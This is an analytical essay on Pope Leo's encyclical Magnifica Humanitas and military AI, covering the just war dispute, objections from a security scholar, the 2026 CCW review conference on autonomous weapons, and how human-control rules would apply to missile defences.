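In the same address Leo said that troubling voices had reached him about autonomous weapons "practically beyond any human reach to govern them effectively". This goes further than paragraph 197, where he calls war with such weapons "less subject to human control". He was repeating what others had told him, and he did not name a weapon. The phrase could mean that operators cannot stop the weapons, or that governments cannot regulate them. A little later he said that every great technical power needs "public control", which suggests that he had governments at least partly in mind.

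### Easier wars and predicted threats

In paragraph 197, Leo repeats the 2025 note's argument that autonomous weapons, being easier to deploy, make war more "feasible" and so violate the principle of last resort. Strictly speaking, only a government can violate that principle, but autonomous weapons could lead it to do so. As Tomasi pointed out in 2014, war is less politically damaging for leaders when their own side suffers no casualties. They may then turn to it before negotiation has failed.

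Leo concludes that "the most rigorous ethical constraints" must govern the development and use of AI in war, partly to avoid an arms race. Like the Vatican departments in 2025, he seems to accept that some military use of AI will continue.

Leo makes a new point in paragraph 198, writing that AI turns defence into "threat prediction" and reduces victims to data. Some arithmetic shows why this could be dangerous. Suppose a state goes through 1,000 tense moments with a rival over many years, and the rival is preparing to attack in ten of them. Software that most people would call accurate detects nine of the ten, but also raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the other 990 cases, which is about 50. Only nine of the 59 alarms, or about 15 per cent, are real. A leader who struck first at every alarm would start about 50 wars that the rival had not planned.

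The *Catechism*, the Church's official summary of its teaching, allows military defence only against an aggressor whose damage is "lasting, grave and certain". An alarm that is wrong five times out of six falls far short of this standard. In his footnote to paragraph 192, Leo also quotes Francis's warning against "preventive" attacks.

But Leo goes too far when he writes that AI "can only" bring about conflict more quickly. The same software might show that a brigade near the border is on a routine exercise and persuade a nervous government to wait. Better information has sometimes calmed a crisis. The danger in the example comes mainly from treating a forecast as a fact.

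### "Artificial moral agents"

Leo also argues in paragraph 198 that moral judgement involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognising the other as a person. He concludes that nobody may entrust "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems. Francis had spoken only of taking human life in his sentence on autonomous weapons at the G7. Leo's rule would also cover software that decided by itself to open a dam above an enemy camp or cut off a city's electricity.

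Leo therefore rejects the idea of "artificial moral agents", a term researchers use for systems designed to make moral judgements themselves. Arkin's ethical governor was an early step toward such systems. Yet Leo also supports instilling "values and sound judgment" in AI systems "as far as possible". He hopes such systems will help people listen to their own consciences, and that AI models will be able to set appropriate boundaries.

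This is a concession, because in 2015 the Holy See's mission compared armed machines to psychopaths and thought that teaching them to imitate sympathy would not help. Leo evidently thinks a machine with good values is better than one without them, even if it has no conscience.

Together, his two positions suggest that a machine may block a killing but not order one. A targeting system could block a strike on an ambulance, but a person would have to decide to fire on a tank. Engineers could build to that rule, and it would prevent some atrocities, but it would not always be safe. If an air defence system misidentifies an incoming missile as an airliner and does not fire, people in the town below die, and that decision is as irreversible as a launch. Leo's rule against irreversible decisions would seem to forbid the machine from making that choice too.

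AI researchers call the effort to make a system act on the values its makers intend "alignment", and in paragraph 107 Leo argues that success at it would not be enough. Cusimano Love (2026), in *The Pope’s Historic Encyclical*, quotes his explanation that a "more moral AI" does not suffice if a few people determine its morality. If a company trained a model that never departed from the principles its staff wrote, hundreds of millions of users would still depend on moral choices made by perhaps thirty people. Leo's objection is about legitimacy, so it would remain even if alignment worked perfectly. Paragraph 98 gives a separate reason to doubt that it does, since it is hard to check which values a poorly understood system has learned.

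Press coverage discussed the encyclical alongside a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, Anthropic sued, and Catholic theologians and ethicists filed a brief in the case, according to the Catholic University of America. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 in September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, although a California court had found a parallel designation unconstitutional (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026).

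### Three criteria and three requirements

In paragraph 199 Leo writes that a "generic type of ethics" is not enough for weapons that use AI, and he sets out three criteria for judging them. In paragraph 200 he adds three requirements that he calls non-negotiable. The table pairs the criteria and requirements by subject.

| Criteria (paragraph 199) | Requirements (paragraph 200) |
|---|---|
| A clear chain of responsibility, covering those who design, train, authorise and use the system | People can retrace and reconstruct how a decision came about |
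| Time for moral judgement before an irreversible decision | Lethal force remains under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control" |
| Protection of civilians when choosing targets and using force | A shared international framework curbs the arms race and protects civilians and vital infrastructure |

Leo counts the people who train the system among those responsible. That makes sense for a machine that learns, because whoever picks the training examples helps determine what it attacks. Italy had argued in 2018 that responsibility falls on those who field and activate a weapon. Leo's chain of responsibility is much longer, and each person in it can blame someone else. He probably had this in mind when he required that people be able to reconstruct decisions, so that nobody can blame "the machine".

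How strict this requirement is depends on whose decisions investigators must be able to reconstruct. They can learn from a good log what the sensor recorded, how the software rated it, who saw the rating and how long she looked before approving the strike, but not why the software rated a tractor as 94 per cent likely to be a tank. If Leo means that people must be able to trace the machine's reasoning, his account of AI in paragraph 98 implies that few modern systems could take any part in targeting. If he means only the human decisions, armies could comply fairly soon, but investigators might still be unable to explain the step at which the mistake happened.

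The criterion about time conflicts with what military planners want. Leo says that speed and efficiency must never be the supreme motive when a decision is irreversible. According to *A Catholic Security Scholar's Case for Responsible Military AI* (Albert, 2026), the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine is meant to "increase the tempo of operations" and shorten the time from detecting a target to firing at it. Leo does not set a minimum time, and no single figure would work, because an officer considering an attack on an apartment block may need an hour, while a ship's crew under missile attack has seconds.

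"Self-aware" may be the most useful word in paragraph 200, though it is an odd way to describe control. An officer who approves targets faster than she can read about them arguably has effective control, since she could stop any strike, and her army can hold her responsible. But she is not aware that she is deciding anything. A simple test would be to ask her the next day what she had considered before approving a particular target. Leo's wording directly covers this loss of awareness through delegation, which Putzer's three adjectives in 2021 did not.

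In the same sentence, Leo forbids anyone to delegate lethal decisions to "opaque or automated processes". The word "or" makes the ban broad, because a process needs only one of these properties to fall under it. A landmine kills automatically, even though anyone can understand how a pressure plate works. A neural network's recommendation is opaque even if a person gives the final order, and an officer who simply follows it has arguably delegated the decision.

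Leo says that those who select targets must not confuse combatants with non-combatants or ignore the effects on "defenseless populations". The first requirement restates the rule of distinction, but more absolutely than the law, which allows for the mistakes that careful attackers sometimes make. The second is broader than the rule of proportionality, since it could cover the dread of people living under circling drones, which the mission described in 2015, as well as deaths and injuries.

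Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) quotes the sentence about human control and treats it as support for a treaty. The group counted 130 states in favour of a legally binding instrument and urged undecided states to listen to the Vatican. This use of the encyclical is reasonable, given what the Holy See's diplomats had been asking for. But a "shared framework" is looser than the "solid legally binding instrument" that Balestrero requested in 2024, and a government that prefers a voluntary code could also claim to want a shared framework.

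### The dispute over "just war"

In paragraph 192, Leo calls "just war" theory "now outdated", because people have too often used it to justify any kind of war. He makes an exception for "self-defense in the strictest sense". His rejection of the theory caused more argument than anything he wrote about AI.

Just war theory, the Catholic Church's traditional account of when fighting is permissible, goes back to Augustine in the fifth century. One part covers the decision to go to war. The *Catechism* requires that the aggressor's damage be grave, that other means have failed, that the defence have serious prospects of success, and that it not cause greater evils than it removes. The other part covers conduct during war and includes the principles of distinction and proportionality.

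The sentence calling just war theory outdated came amid a political dispute over the war with Iran. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and in April Vice President JD Vance answered Leo's criticism of war by invoking the thousand-year tradition of just war theory. On a flight on 6 June, twelve days after presenting the encyclical, Leo told journalists that the theory dates from centuries when nobody could imagine modern weapons, as KSUT's *Pope Leo says war with Iran is not a 'just war'* (2026) reports. But he also applied the theory on that flight, saying that in Iran "the criteria for a just war are not present", according to Word on Fire's *‘Magnifica Humanitas’ and the Just War Theory* (2026).

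Leo can drop just war theory and still rely on distinction and proportionality when he discusses how armies fight. Both rules are part of humanitarian law, which binds aggressors and defenders equally. Just Security's *A Primer on Just War Theory and the Iran War* describes a significant overlap between the theory and modern international law. Someone who rejects all war can also accept the rules on moral grounds, just as someone who wants to close every prison can still insist that guards must not beat prisoners.

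The principles about when to fight are harder to separate from just war theory. Leo appeals to last resort in paragraph 197 and to proportionality "in responding to aggression" in paragraph 203. Neither means much unless some wars are permissible. Winright (2026), in *Did Pope Leo actually reject just war theory*, concludes from these passages that Leo did not reject it, and cites the philosopher Gregory Reichberg for the same observation. The philosopher Edward Feser, quoted in Catholic Moral Theology's *Is the Ethic Behind Just War Outdated*, thinks Leo considers the principles sound, and outdated only when used to justify a war for anything beyond strict defence.

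Feser's reading fits the encyclical as a whole better than the headlines did. katolsk.no (2026) reports that Reichberg would first ask what Leo means by "war". If Leo means war as an instrument of policy, whose revival he condemns in paragraph 190, he can reject it without giving up the right to resist an invasion. Still, Leo called the theory outdated when he could have written that governments had abused it, so it was reasonable for readers to take him at his word.

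His two reasons also have different implications. If the problem is that people abuse the theory, the remedy would seem to be applying it more strictly. Winright recalls the American Jesuit John Courtney Murray's reply that people break the Ten Commandments without making them obsolete. If the problem is modern weapons, Leo is arguing that today's wars nearly always do more harm than they prevent. But that is a judgement of proportionality, so he would be using the theory to reach his conclusion. The argument is also much more convincing about nuclear war than about a village that shoots down an attacking drone.

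Word on Fire asks what would replace just war theory, and suggests that the alternatives, such as a calculation of whatever works or the "realist" view that morality has no place in war, are worse. It also criticizes Leo for seeming to treat all sides alike when Russia deliberately attacks civilians and Ukraine does not. Stimson (2026), in *Just War Theory in a Changing World Order*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, calls abandoning just war principles a "surrender". Catholic Culture's *No, the just-war tradition is not ‘outdated’* is milder, arguing that the tradition needs updating and that Leo himself uses its reasoning against autonomous weapons.

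Cusimano Love, who advises the Holy See's mission at the United Nations, defends paragraph 192 in *Arms Control Today*. She argues that the Church's main tradition is "just peace", which aims to prevent and end wars, and that Leo is restoring Augustine's own emphasis. She counts 67 uses of "peace" in the encyclical and one of "just war". She still expects him to keep the exception for self-defence, which she takes to cover Ukraine. Some Catholic peace groups, such as Pax Christi USA, want to go further and abandon the just war tradition completely, as the Church abandoned its support for the death penalty. A former naval officer also supported Leo in First Things' *An Evangelical Update to Just War Theory*, writing that the ethics he learned at the US Naval Academy were of little practical use in an age of drone warfare.

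International law and paragraphs 199 and 200 partly answer the critics' question, since they offer guidance on how to fight. They help much less with the decision to fight, and the words "in the strictest sense" make that decision harder in some cases. In 2014 Tomasi said that the world must act to save the minorities of northern Iraq from the Islamic State once other means had failed, and that this could include "disarming the aggressor". A foreign army that did so would be defending other people, so Leo's exception may not cover it. In The Tablet's *Just war in the age of AI* (2026), five scholars made the related point that someone must still work out when self-defence permits armed force.

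The dispute could weaken parts of the Holy See's position on autonomous weapons. A government could now easily, if unfairly, reply that the pope himself considers last resort an outdated idea. But the argument that killing requires a person's moral judgement does not depend on any theory of when wars are just.

### Craig Albert's case for military AI

The most careful objection came in July 2026 from Craig Albert, a Catholic political scientist who directs graduate programmes in intelligence and security at Augusta University in Georgia. He accepts that a person must make every lethal decision and that nobody should use fully autonomous weapons. He disagrees about the other military uses of AI, since a system can help an officer choose a target without carrying out the attack.

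Albert thinks such systems could save civilians by identifying targets more accurately, estimating the damage from a strike, or detecting that civilians have suddenly surrounded a target. He also argues that authoritarian states and armed groups are adopting military AI without moral restraint, and that if democracies abstain, the vulnerable people Leo wants to protect will be less safe.

He admits that the evidence does not yet show that AI reduces civilian deaths, and that the wars in Gaza and Iran support Leo's warning. He also thinks current safeguards are too weak. The Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining them, and a person who approves strikes mechanically under time pressure provides little oversight. He therefore wants Congress to withhold money from military AI programmes that cannot demonstrate human control, testing, legal review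 and accountability, and wants the United States to require similar standards of its allies.

Much of this is compatible with the encyclical. Leo asks for rigorous constraints on military AI, and Albert sees a "narrow door" in that request for his own position. Albert adds that if Leo wants to halt development, he respectfully disagrees.

The best reply to Albert is in a backgrounder from the US bishops' conference (USCCB), *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (2026), which doesn't mention him. The bishops argue that technology that seems to reduce the losses of war makes it easier to decide to fight. They were writing mainly about weapons that remove people altogether, but the argument also applies to AI that only assists people. Albert's case rests on the harm done by each strike, but the total harm also depends on the number of strikes. Suppose an army attacks ten targets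 a day and kills two civilians each time, or 20 in all. New software makes the strikes more precise and halves the deaths from each, but it finds targets so quickly that the army now attacks 40 a day and kills 40 civilians.

Most of Albert's safeguards would not prevent this. Each of the 40 strikes could have a lawful target, a proper record and an attentive officer. Democratic oversight might help, if legislators asked about the number of attacks as well as their accuracy. The example seems realistic, given his own evidence about the Pentagon's push for a faster tempo.

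The reply is weaker when an army is resisting an invasion, because the invader largely determines the amount of fighting. A defender who must stop a given number of tanks does better with software that spares more of the people living nearby. Albert's argument is therefore strongest in the one case that Leo exempts from his criticism of just war, and much weaker for a government deciding whether to start a war.

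## The Seventh Review Conference, November 2026

In *Magnifica humanitas* Leo asked for a shared international framework on weapons that use AI. Governments had a chance to begin writing one six months later, when the parties to the CCW opened their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva on 16 November 2026. A clear majority favoured negotiating a binding treaty, but early on Saturday 21 November the parties settled for two more years of talks about an "instrument" that may not be legally binding.

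### The road to Geneva

UN Secretary-General Guterres had asked states to conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, and the Holy See adopted his deadline. In autumn 2024 it supported his call for negotiations on prohibiting weapons that "function without human control or oversight". On 22 May 2025 the Holy See (2025) told a meeting in New York that it "strongly supports" a binding instrument. That September the Holy See (2025) warned that AI was rapidly entering "conventional and nuclear weapon systems". The nuclear part of this warning fell outside the CCW, which covers only conventional weapons.

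In December 2025, Leo also warned that AI weapons had made the tragedy of armed conflict worse and that political and military leaders were increasingly escaping responsibility by leaving life-and-death decisions to machines (Payne, 2026, *Santa Sé pede à ONU proibição de armas autônomas com inteligência artificial*).

Support for a treaty was growing among governments too. ICT4Peace's *Geneva Talks on Autonomous Weapons* reports that in September 2025, 39 parties led by Brazil said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's draft. Two months later, Brazil and four other states submitted a paper on the group's work on behalf of 44 states, including France, Germany and Pakistan (United Nations, 2025).

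While the Holy See was asking for a moratorium, the United States, the largest military power, was pursuing a policy of accelerating AI that included developing autonomous weapons. Crux reports that this policy was under way when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent a memo to all branches of the armed forces in January 2026. In February the Holy See told the Conference on Disarmament, the UN's permanent disarmament forum in Geneva, that turning AI into a weapon was a chief cause of a moral crisis. It also complained that governments were largely sidelining the institutions they had built after 1945 to prevent catastrophe.

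In a paper for the conference, the ICRC (2026) proposed that states launch negotiations on a new CCW protocol at the meeting and pass a General Assembly resolution in support. In August Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" by letting machines target people autonomously. The GGE then adopted its final report on 3 September. Magnus Løvold, a newsletter writer who favours a treaty, thought the United States and Russia had heavily watered down the report.

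### "Machines are tools, not persons"

On 30 October Leo himself urged the states about to meet in Geneva to take concrete measures to ban lethal autonomous weapons, according to ABC Color's *El papa exhorta a que adopten medidas concretas para prohibir las armas* (2026). *Pope Leo wants to disarm AI* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his reminder that "machines are tools, not persons".

Few delegates would have disagreed. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025) had already stated that humanitarian law places obligations on states and individuals, "not on machines". But the principle alone doesn't support a ban, because a government that wants autonomous weapons can also call them tools and conclude that the ordinary law on weapons is enough. Leo also has to argue that this particular tool takes over a judgement that a person ought to make.

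Leo's appeal also urges caution on the grounds of reliability. Silverman (2026), in *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks*, quotes him as writing that "a reliable system that serves the human person is of greater value" than an exceptionally powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control. Suppose an army can buy one of two munitions. The first finds 70 of every 100 enemy vehicles, and its engineers understand why it misses the others. The second finds 90, but once in a few hundred flights it attacks something for reasons nobody can discover. Leo's principle favours the first, though an army losing a war might still choose the second. Many officers would probably agree with Leo, whether or not they share Catholic beliefs about conscience, because commanders have to plan around what their weapons will do.

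Leo also asked for "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight", whereas the encyclical's phrase is "effective, self-aware and responsible human control". "Informed" is easier to check than "self-aware", because investigators can list what an officer knew when she approved a strike. "Oversight" is weaker than "control", since someone can oversee a process without deciding anything. The difference may come from translation, and three weeks later the diplomats returned to the encyclical's wording.

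### The working paper on dignity and human agency

The Holy See's working paper for the conference, CCW/CONF.VII/WP.10, has an introduction and sections on human dignity, human agency and the way forward. Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists them.

The Holy See started from the GGE's September report. According to InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026), the Holy See argued that states had learned enough and should now turn their knowledge into a concrete framework. PCh24.pl's *Stolica Apostolska podkreśla* (2026) reports that it considered this urgent because armies are testing increasingly autonomous weapons on the battlefield, perhaps faster than anyone can devise legal and ethical safeguards.

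The Holy See based its argument about dignity on the encyclical. Catholic World Report's *Holy See to UN weapons conference* (2026) quotes it as writing that AI has made war "faster and more impersonal" by "reducing victims to data", and that leaving lethal decisions to AI separates those responsible from the "human cost of conflicts". The Holy See also repeated its earlier argument that distinction and proportionality require human virtues that no machine can exercise.

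The Holy See added that making peace and rebuilding afterwards "also depend on how hostilities are conducted", a more general version of its mission's doubt in 2015 that a defeated people could live at peace under the victor's robots. The argument has some merit, since a town may find a truce easier to accept if its people remember an enemy officer who let their ambulances through, and they are unlikely to remember a drone in the same way. But people also remember neighbours murdered by soldiers they could name, and such memories have kept many conflicts going. The argument needs evidence about which memories matter more.

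The part on human agency addresses automation bias, which Putzer's 2021 adjectives largely missed. PCh24.pl reports the Holy See's warning that relying too heavily on automated assessments can weaken a person's independent judgement even when she formally supervises the system. The Holy See therefore wanted technical support to remain subordinate to human judgement and identifiable people to answer for each decision. It also repeated Leo's rule that speed must not come first when a decision is irreversible.

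Negotiators would still have to decide how long an officer needs to consider a target, or how many targets she may approve in an hour. A treaty limited to LAWS also might not cover a real way of losing control that the Holy See had identified. If software only recommends targets and an officer approves each one, the weapon does not select its target without human intervention, so it probably falls outside the GGE's description of LAWS.

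The diplomats kept the dispute over just war theory out of the working paper, which concerns how armies fight and not when they may do so. InfoVaticana notes that in the same week Cardinal Michael Czerny, presenting the encyclical in Sofia, said that Leo considers the theory outdated. Leaving it out was sensible, because a government under attack could support every proposal in the paper without giving up its right to self-defence.

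### What the Holy See wanted to prohibit

The Holy See asked for a moratorium on developing and using LAWS while states negotiated a binding agreement. It also asked for a "clear and specific prohibition" on weapons that target people and on those whose use "can be expected to cause accidental human casualties", as Catholic Culture quotes it. According to InfoVaticana, the treaty would regulate other LAWS. The proposal is a two-tier approach, and the moratorium is broader than the permanent ban. For example, states might have to stop using an autonomous weapon that attacks only unoccupied equipment until they agreed on a treaty, and could then use it again under the treaty's rules.

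The ban on weapons that target people follows the ICRC's 2021 proposal, which separated them from weapons that target objects. Francis left open at the G7 whether a weapon that selects only objects should be forbidden simply for being autonomous, and the ban does not forbid it on that ground.

The ban on weapons expected to cause accidental casualties is much stricter than existing law. The proportionality rule permits some expected civilian deaths, whereas the Holy See's wording would permit no expected accidental deaths. The wording also refers to "human" rather than civilian casualties, which raises the case of the Harpy again. However, "accidental" is an odd word for a radar crew's deaths if the attacker foresaw them and may have wanted them.

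The scope of the Holy See's proposed ban depends on what "use" means. Suppose a city's automatic air defences fire 1,000 interceptors in a winter, and falling debris kills a bystander about once in every 500 firings. The commander should expect no deaths from any one firing, but about two over the winter. If "use" means a single firing, the ban would permit the system. If it means the whole deployment, the ban would prohibit defences that may have saved hundreds of people. A drafter could fix this by requiring that the expected harm be negligible, or by exempting defence against incoming missiles, but negotiators would have to agree where to set the limit.

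### When opposing algorithms meet

According to Catholic Culture, the Holy See also warned that opposing sides' algorithms might interact in unforeseen ways and set off "a rapid and uncontrollable escalation". This warning is closer to AI researchers' fears about unexpected behaviour than anything in the 2021 proposals.

Fighting could start without a fault in either side's system. Two hostile navies might have uncrewed boats in the same strait. One navy's software jams any radar that follows its boats for more than ten seconds. The second navy's software treats jamming as the start of an attack and fires at the source. While watching a fishing vessel, one of the second navy's boats happens to keep an enemy boat in its radar beam for eleven seconds, and within a minute both fleets are firing. Each admiral had approved rules that looked reasonable, but neither had seen the other's. Testing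 probably wouldn't reveal the danger, because rivals don't share their software.

A ban on targeting people would not prevent this, since in the example boats fire only at boats. Requiring a person to approve the first shot would help, as would an agreement between the two navies on signals and safe distances, like the one the United States and the Soviet Union made in 1972 for their crewed ships. The warning therefore supports the moratorium and the rules for permitted weapons much better than the Holy See's permanent ban.

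### What had changed since 2021

The 2026 paper repeated the 2021 calls for a moratorium and a binding agreement. Its main advance was to name types of weapon that a treaty should ban. Governments could interpret Putzer's standard of human supervision in many ways. The proposed ban gives opponents something more definite to reject, but supporters can also put it in a draft.

Putzer's requirement of "consistent" supervision did not carry over in the same form. As Zengarini reported it, this meant that a weapon must never be able to contradict the main purpose its commander had set. "Effective" control presumably includes this, but an engineer would find the older wording easier to test.

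The Holy See also revived its proposal for an international AI organisation. In the 2021 proposal, the organisation's main task was to share peaceful technology. InfoVaticana describes the revived version as overseeing the development of autonomous weapons, which would make it more like an inspectorate. It would also be harder to create, because the states with the most weapons development to inspect are the least willing to agree even to negotiations.

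According to PCh24.pl, the Holy See said that "disarming" technology means accepting that some technical capabilities should be held back, or placed under common limits, if they threaten human dignity and future peace. Leo's definition in the encyclical concerned the mentality of competition among companies and states. Governments can hardly legislate against a mentality, so the diplomats' narrower definition, which covers capabilities that governments can agree to limit, is much more suitable for a treaty.

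### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia blocked the agenda on Monday, at the start of the conference. On Tuesday Pakistan told the delegates that their decision "makes or breaks the credibility of this convention".

The main proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led its supporters, according to the legal news service Jurist, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were merely open to it. If all 98 were parties to the CCW, they made up about three quarters of its members.

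Three quarters was not enough under the consensus rule. The table shows the wording over the last days of the conference, as Løvold reconstructs it.

| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would "specify" and "codify" existing law |
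| Friday night | A protocol; later, "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Supporters of a treaty gave up the most important point first, when they accepted an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" and so lost the mandate for a treaty. At two in the morning, they were defending the word "negotiate" mainly as a sign of seriousness. Russia reportedly objected to that word and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and supporters dropped both. The CCW exists to agree such measures on weapons, and its full title contains almost the same phrase.

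Delegates said in the corridors that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. If that is true, Russia would not have accepted the word "negotiations" however it was qualified. But the last sessions were closed, and Løvold's account of who objected to what depends partly on what delegates told him. Jurist names the United States and Russia as opponents, while Haski (2026), in *Non vietare le armi autonome è un fallimento per l’umanità*, adds Israel.

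The final mandate gives the GGE two years, 2027 and 2028, to write its instrument. The group will recommend only at the end whether this should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, so Russia or the United States can still block a protocol then. The Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, who presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, called it an "empty agreement".

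Some evidence supports Thöni. In 2021 the parties asked the GGE to elaborate "possible measures", and in 2023 to formulate elements of an instrument. It may now write the instrument, and the mandate does not prevent a delegation from proposing prohibitions. But the Holy See had wanted a treaty finished by 2026, and the parties have still not agreed that the instrument will be a treaty.

### Why the opponents objected

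The United States preferred voluntary norms to an immediate treaty. It had given part of its reasoning in the GGE the year before, when it repeated its 2021 argument that humanitarian law does not itself require human control. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that Britain, in reply, accepted the point but said control is essential for complying with the law, because people must be able to make informed judgements about a weapon and limit its effects. Brazil agreed and liked the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control" because different weapons and surroundings need different kinds of control.

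Britain's reply seems right for most of today's weapons. But it treats human control as a means of complying with the law, so unlike the Holy See's moral argument, it would lose force if machines one day complied better without human control.

Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous technology. It cited a paper it submitted in 2024, in which it said that the GGE must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests and work by consensus. Wanting such a balance is not unreasonable in itself, since the law of war has always balanced military need against humanity. No one in Geneva denies that existing law applies.

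Existing law may still not be enough. States already had rules against weapons that cause unnecessary suffering when they agreed to a protocol specifically banning blinding lasers. Russia's position is also hard to reconcile with its refusal on Friday to negotiate a protocol that would only have specified and codified existing law. If humanitarian law already fully governs these weapons, Russia should have had little to lose from such a protocol.

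A defender of Russia or the United States could answer that codifying a disputed rule settles the dispute. A protocol that recorded human control as part of existing law would make Britain's interpretation binding on every state that joined. That is a coherent reason to resist, but anyone who gives it concedes that the present law is unclear on the point, which is the majority's best argument for writing a new instrument.

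### How much influence the Holy See had

The Holy See had little visible effect on the outcome. It was not among the seven states that led the push for a protocol, nor among the 44 named sponsors of the November 2025 paper. It had a much more direct role in 2007, when it belonged to the Core Group that wrote the cluster munitions treaty. Its working paper is dated 19 November, and by that evening the main proposal had already collapsed. The date may only record when the UN processed the document, since the Holy See's 2021 paper is dated after that year's conference closed. Whenever the paper was submitted, neither the moratorium nor the AI organisation it proposed appears in the successive mandates that Løvold describes.

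Six of the seven leading states, all but New Zealand, have a strong Catholic tradition. This is weak evidence of the Holy See's influence. Austria, Brazil, Ireland and Mexico were already pressing for an ambitious result in 2021, so an encyclical published in May 2026 cannot explain their position. These governments have also long supported disarmament treaties for secular reasons. Better evidence would be a government that changed its position and cited Leo in doing so, or a phrase in the GGE's draft that delegates took from the Holy See.

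The Holy See's influence on campaigners is easier to show. Within a day of the encyclical's publication, Human Rights Watch quoted both Leo and Francis in its case for a treaty. Jonathan Frerichs of Pax Christi International told Catholic Review that "The Holy See has said it as well as anybody," referring to the principle that nobody may outsource life-and-death decisions to a machine. Both groups already opposed these weapons, but the Holy See gave them a well-known moral authority to quote and a state that would repeat the argument at the talks. That probably helped keep the subject on the agenda after 2014, though nobody can measure how much.

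### Staying in the convention or leaving it

Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people from AI weapons must now work elsewhere. One possibility is the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Assembly cannot bind governments by resolution, but it can convene a conference to write a treaty, or adopt a finished text and open it for signature. In 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. States could try the same with the GGE's draft, although it is less complete than the Arms Trade Treaty text was.

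The Holy See cannot vote in the General Assembly, but it can vote at some treaty conferences. In 2017 it voted for the treaty banning nuclear weapons at a conference the Assembly had convened.

A group of willing states could also write a treaty outside the UN, as other groups did for landmines and cluster munitions. If they used voting rules like those for the landmine ban, this would probably be the fastest way to agree on a text with real prohibitions.

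The main argument for staying in the CCW is that a treaty without Russia, the United States and Israel would leave some of the most important developers of these weapons free to continue. In UN consultations on autonomous weapons, the Government of the Netherlands stressed that the CCW, unlike some other weapons treaties, includes all the major military powers among its 128 parties.

A CCW protocol would not bind those states either unless they chose to join it, which weakens that argument. Staying in the CCW keeps the military powers involved in drafting, which may make them more willing to accept the result, and gives supporters advice from people who know how the weapons work. But any of those powers can delay the text or strip it of substance, and the CCW has not produced a new protocol since 2003.

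Recent experience with the landmine ban should caution those who want to leave Geneva and negotiate a separate treaty. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they would withdraw from the ban because they feared Russia, which had never joined it. Finland, one of the 44 states behind the November 2025 paper on autonomous weapons, may well support rules negotiated in a forum that includes Russia but refuse to sign a treaty that leaves Russia out. A separate treaty could therefore lose the support of some of the 98 states counted in Geneva, probably starting with those that have a dangerous neighbour.

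Supporters can delay the choice by attending the GGE until 2028 while preparing a stronger text elsewhere. The prospect of a separate treaty might also persuade the United States to accept more in Geneva. CCW talks on cluster munitions likewise continued while the Oslo process was writing its treaty. In November 2008 the Holy See opposed the weaker draft from those talks, and it could do the same in 2028 if the GGE's instrument contains no prohibitions. But blocking that instrument would also mean rejecting the only rules on autonomous weapons that Russia and the United States were prepared to accept.

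## Human control tested on four kinds of weapon

The GGE has until the end of 2028 to write its instrument, and before then delegates will need to know which real weapons it would affect. The Holy See has given them two texts to work from. Its November 2026 working paper would ban LAWS that target people and, according to Catholic Culture, any that "can be expected to cause accidental human casualties". Leo's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) applies more widely, setting requirements for any weapon that uses AI. These include time for moral judgement and "effective, self-aware and responsible human control" of lethal force.

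Both are more useful than the formula the Holy See supported in 2024, a ban on weapons that "function without human control or oversight". A person switches on, launches or approves each of the weapons below, so a government could say that none of them fits that description.

### Defences against missiles

Many warships and bases have guns or interceptors that can detect an incoming missile, track it and fire without waiting for a person. The crew decides when to switch on the automatic mode. Suppose a missile flying at 300 metres a second appears on a ship's radar 15 kilometres away. The crew has 50 seconds before it hits. An officer who needs 20 seconds for each target can deal with two missiles, but not with six that arrive together. An attack drone flying at 50 metres a second would give her five minutes, so the case for automatic fire would be much weaker.

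The Holy See's prohibition would allow automatic fire at missiles and drones, because they carry no people and the ban concerns weapons that "target human beings". The encyclical's use of the word "lethal" would also allow it, since destroying a missile kills no one. Leo's wider rule against entrusting "irreversible" decisions to machines would forbid these defences if read literally, but he is very unlikely to have meant it to cover them.

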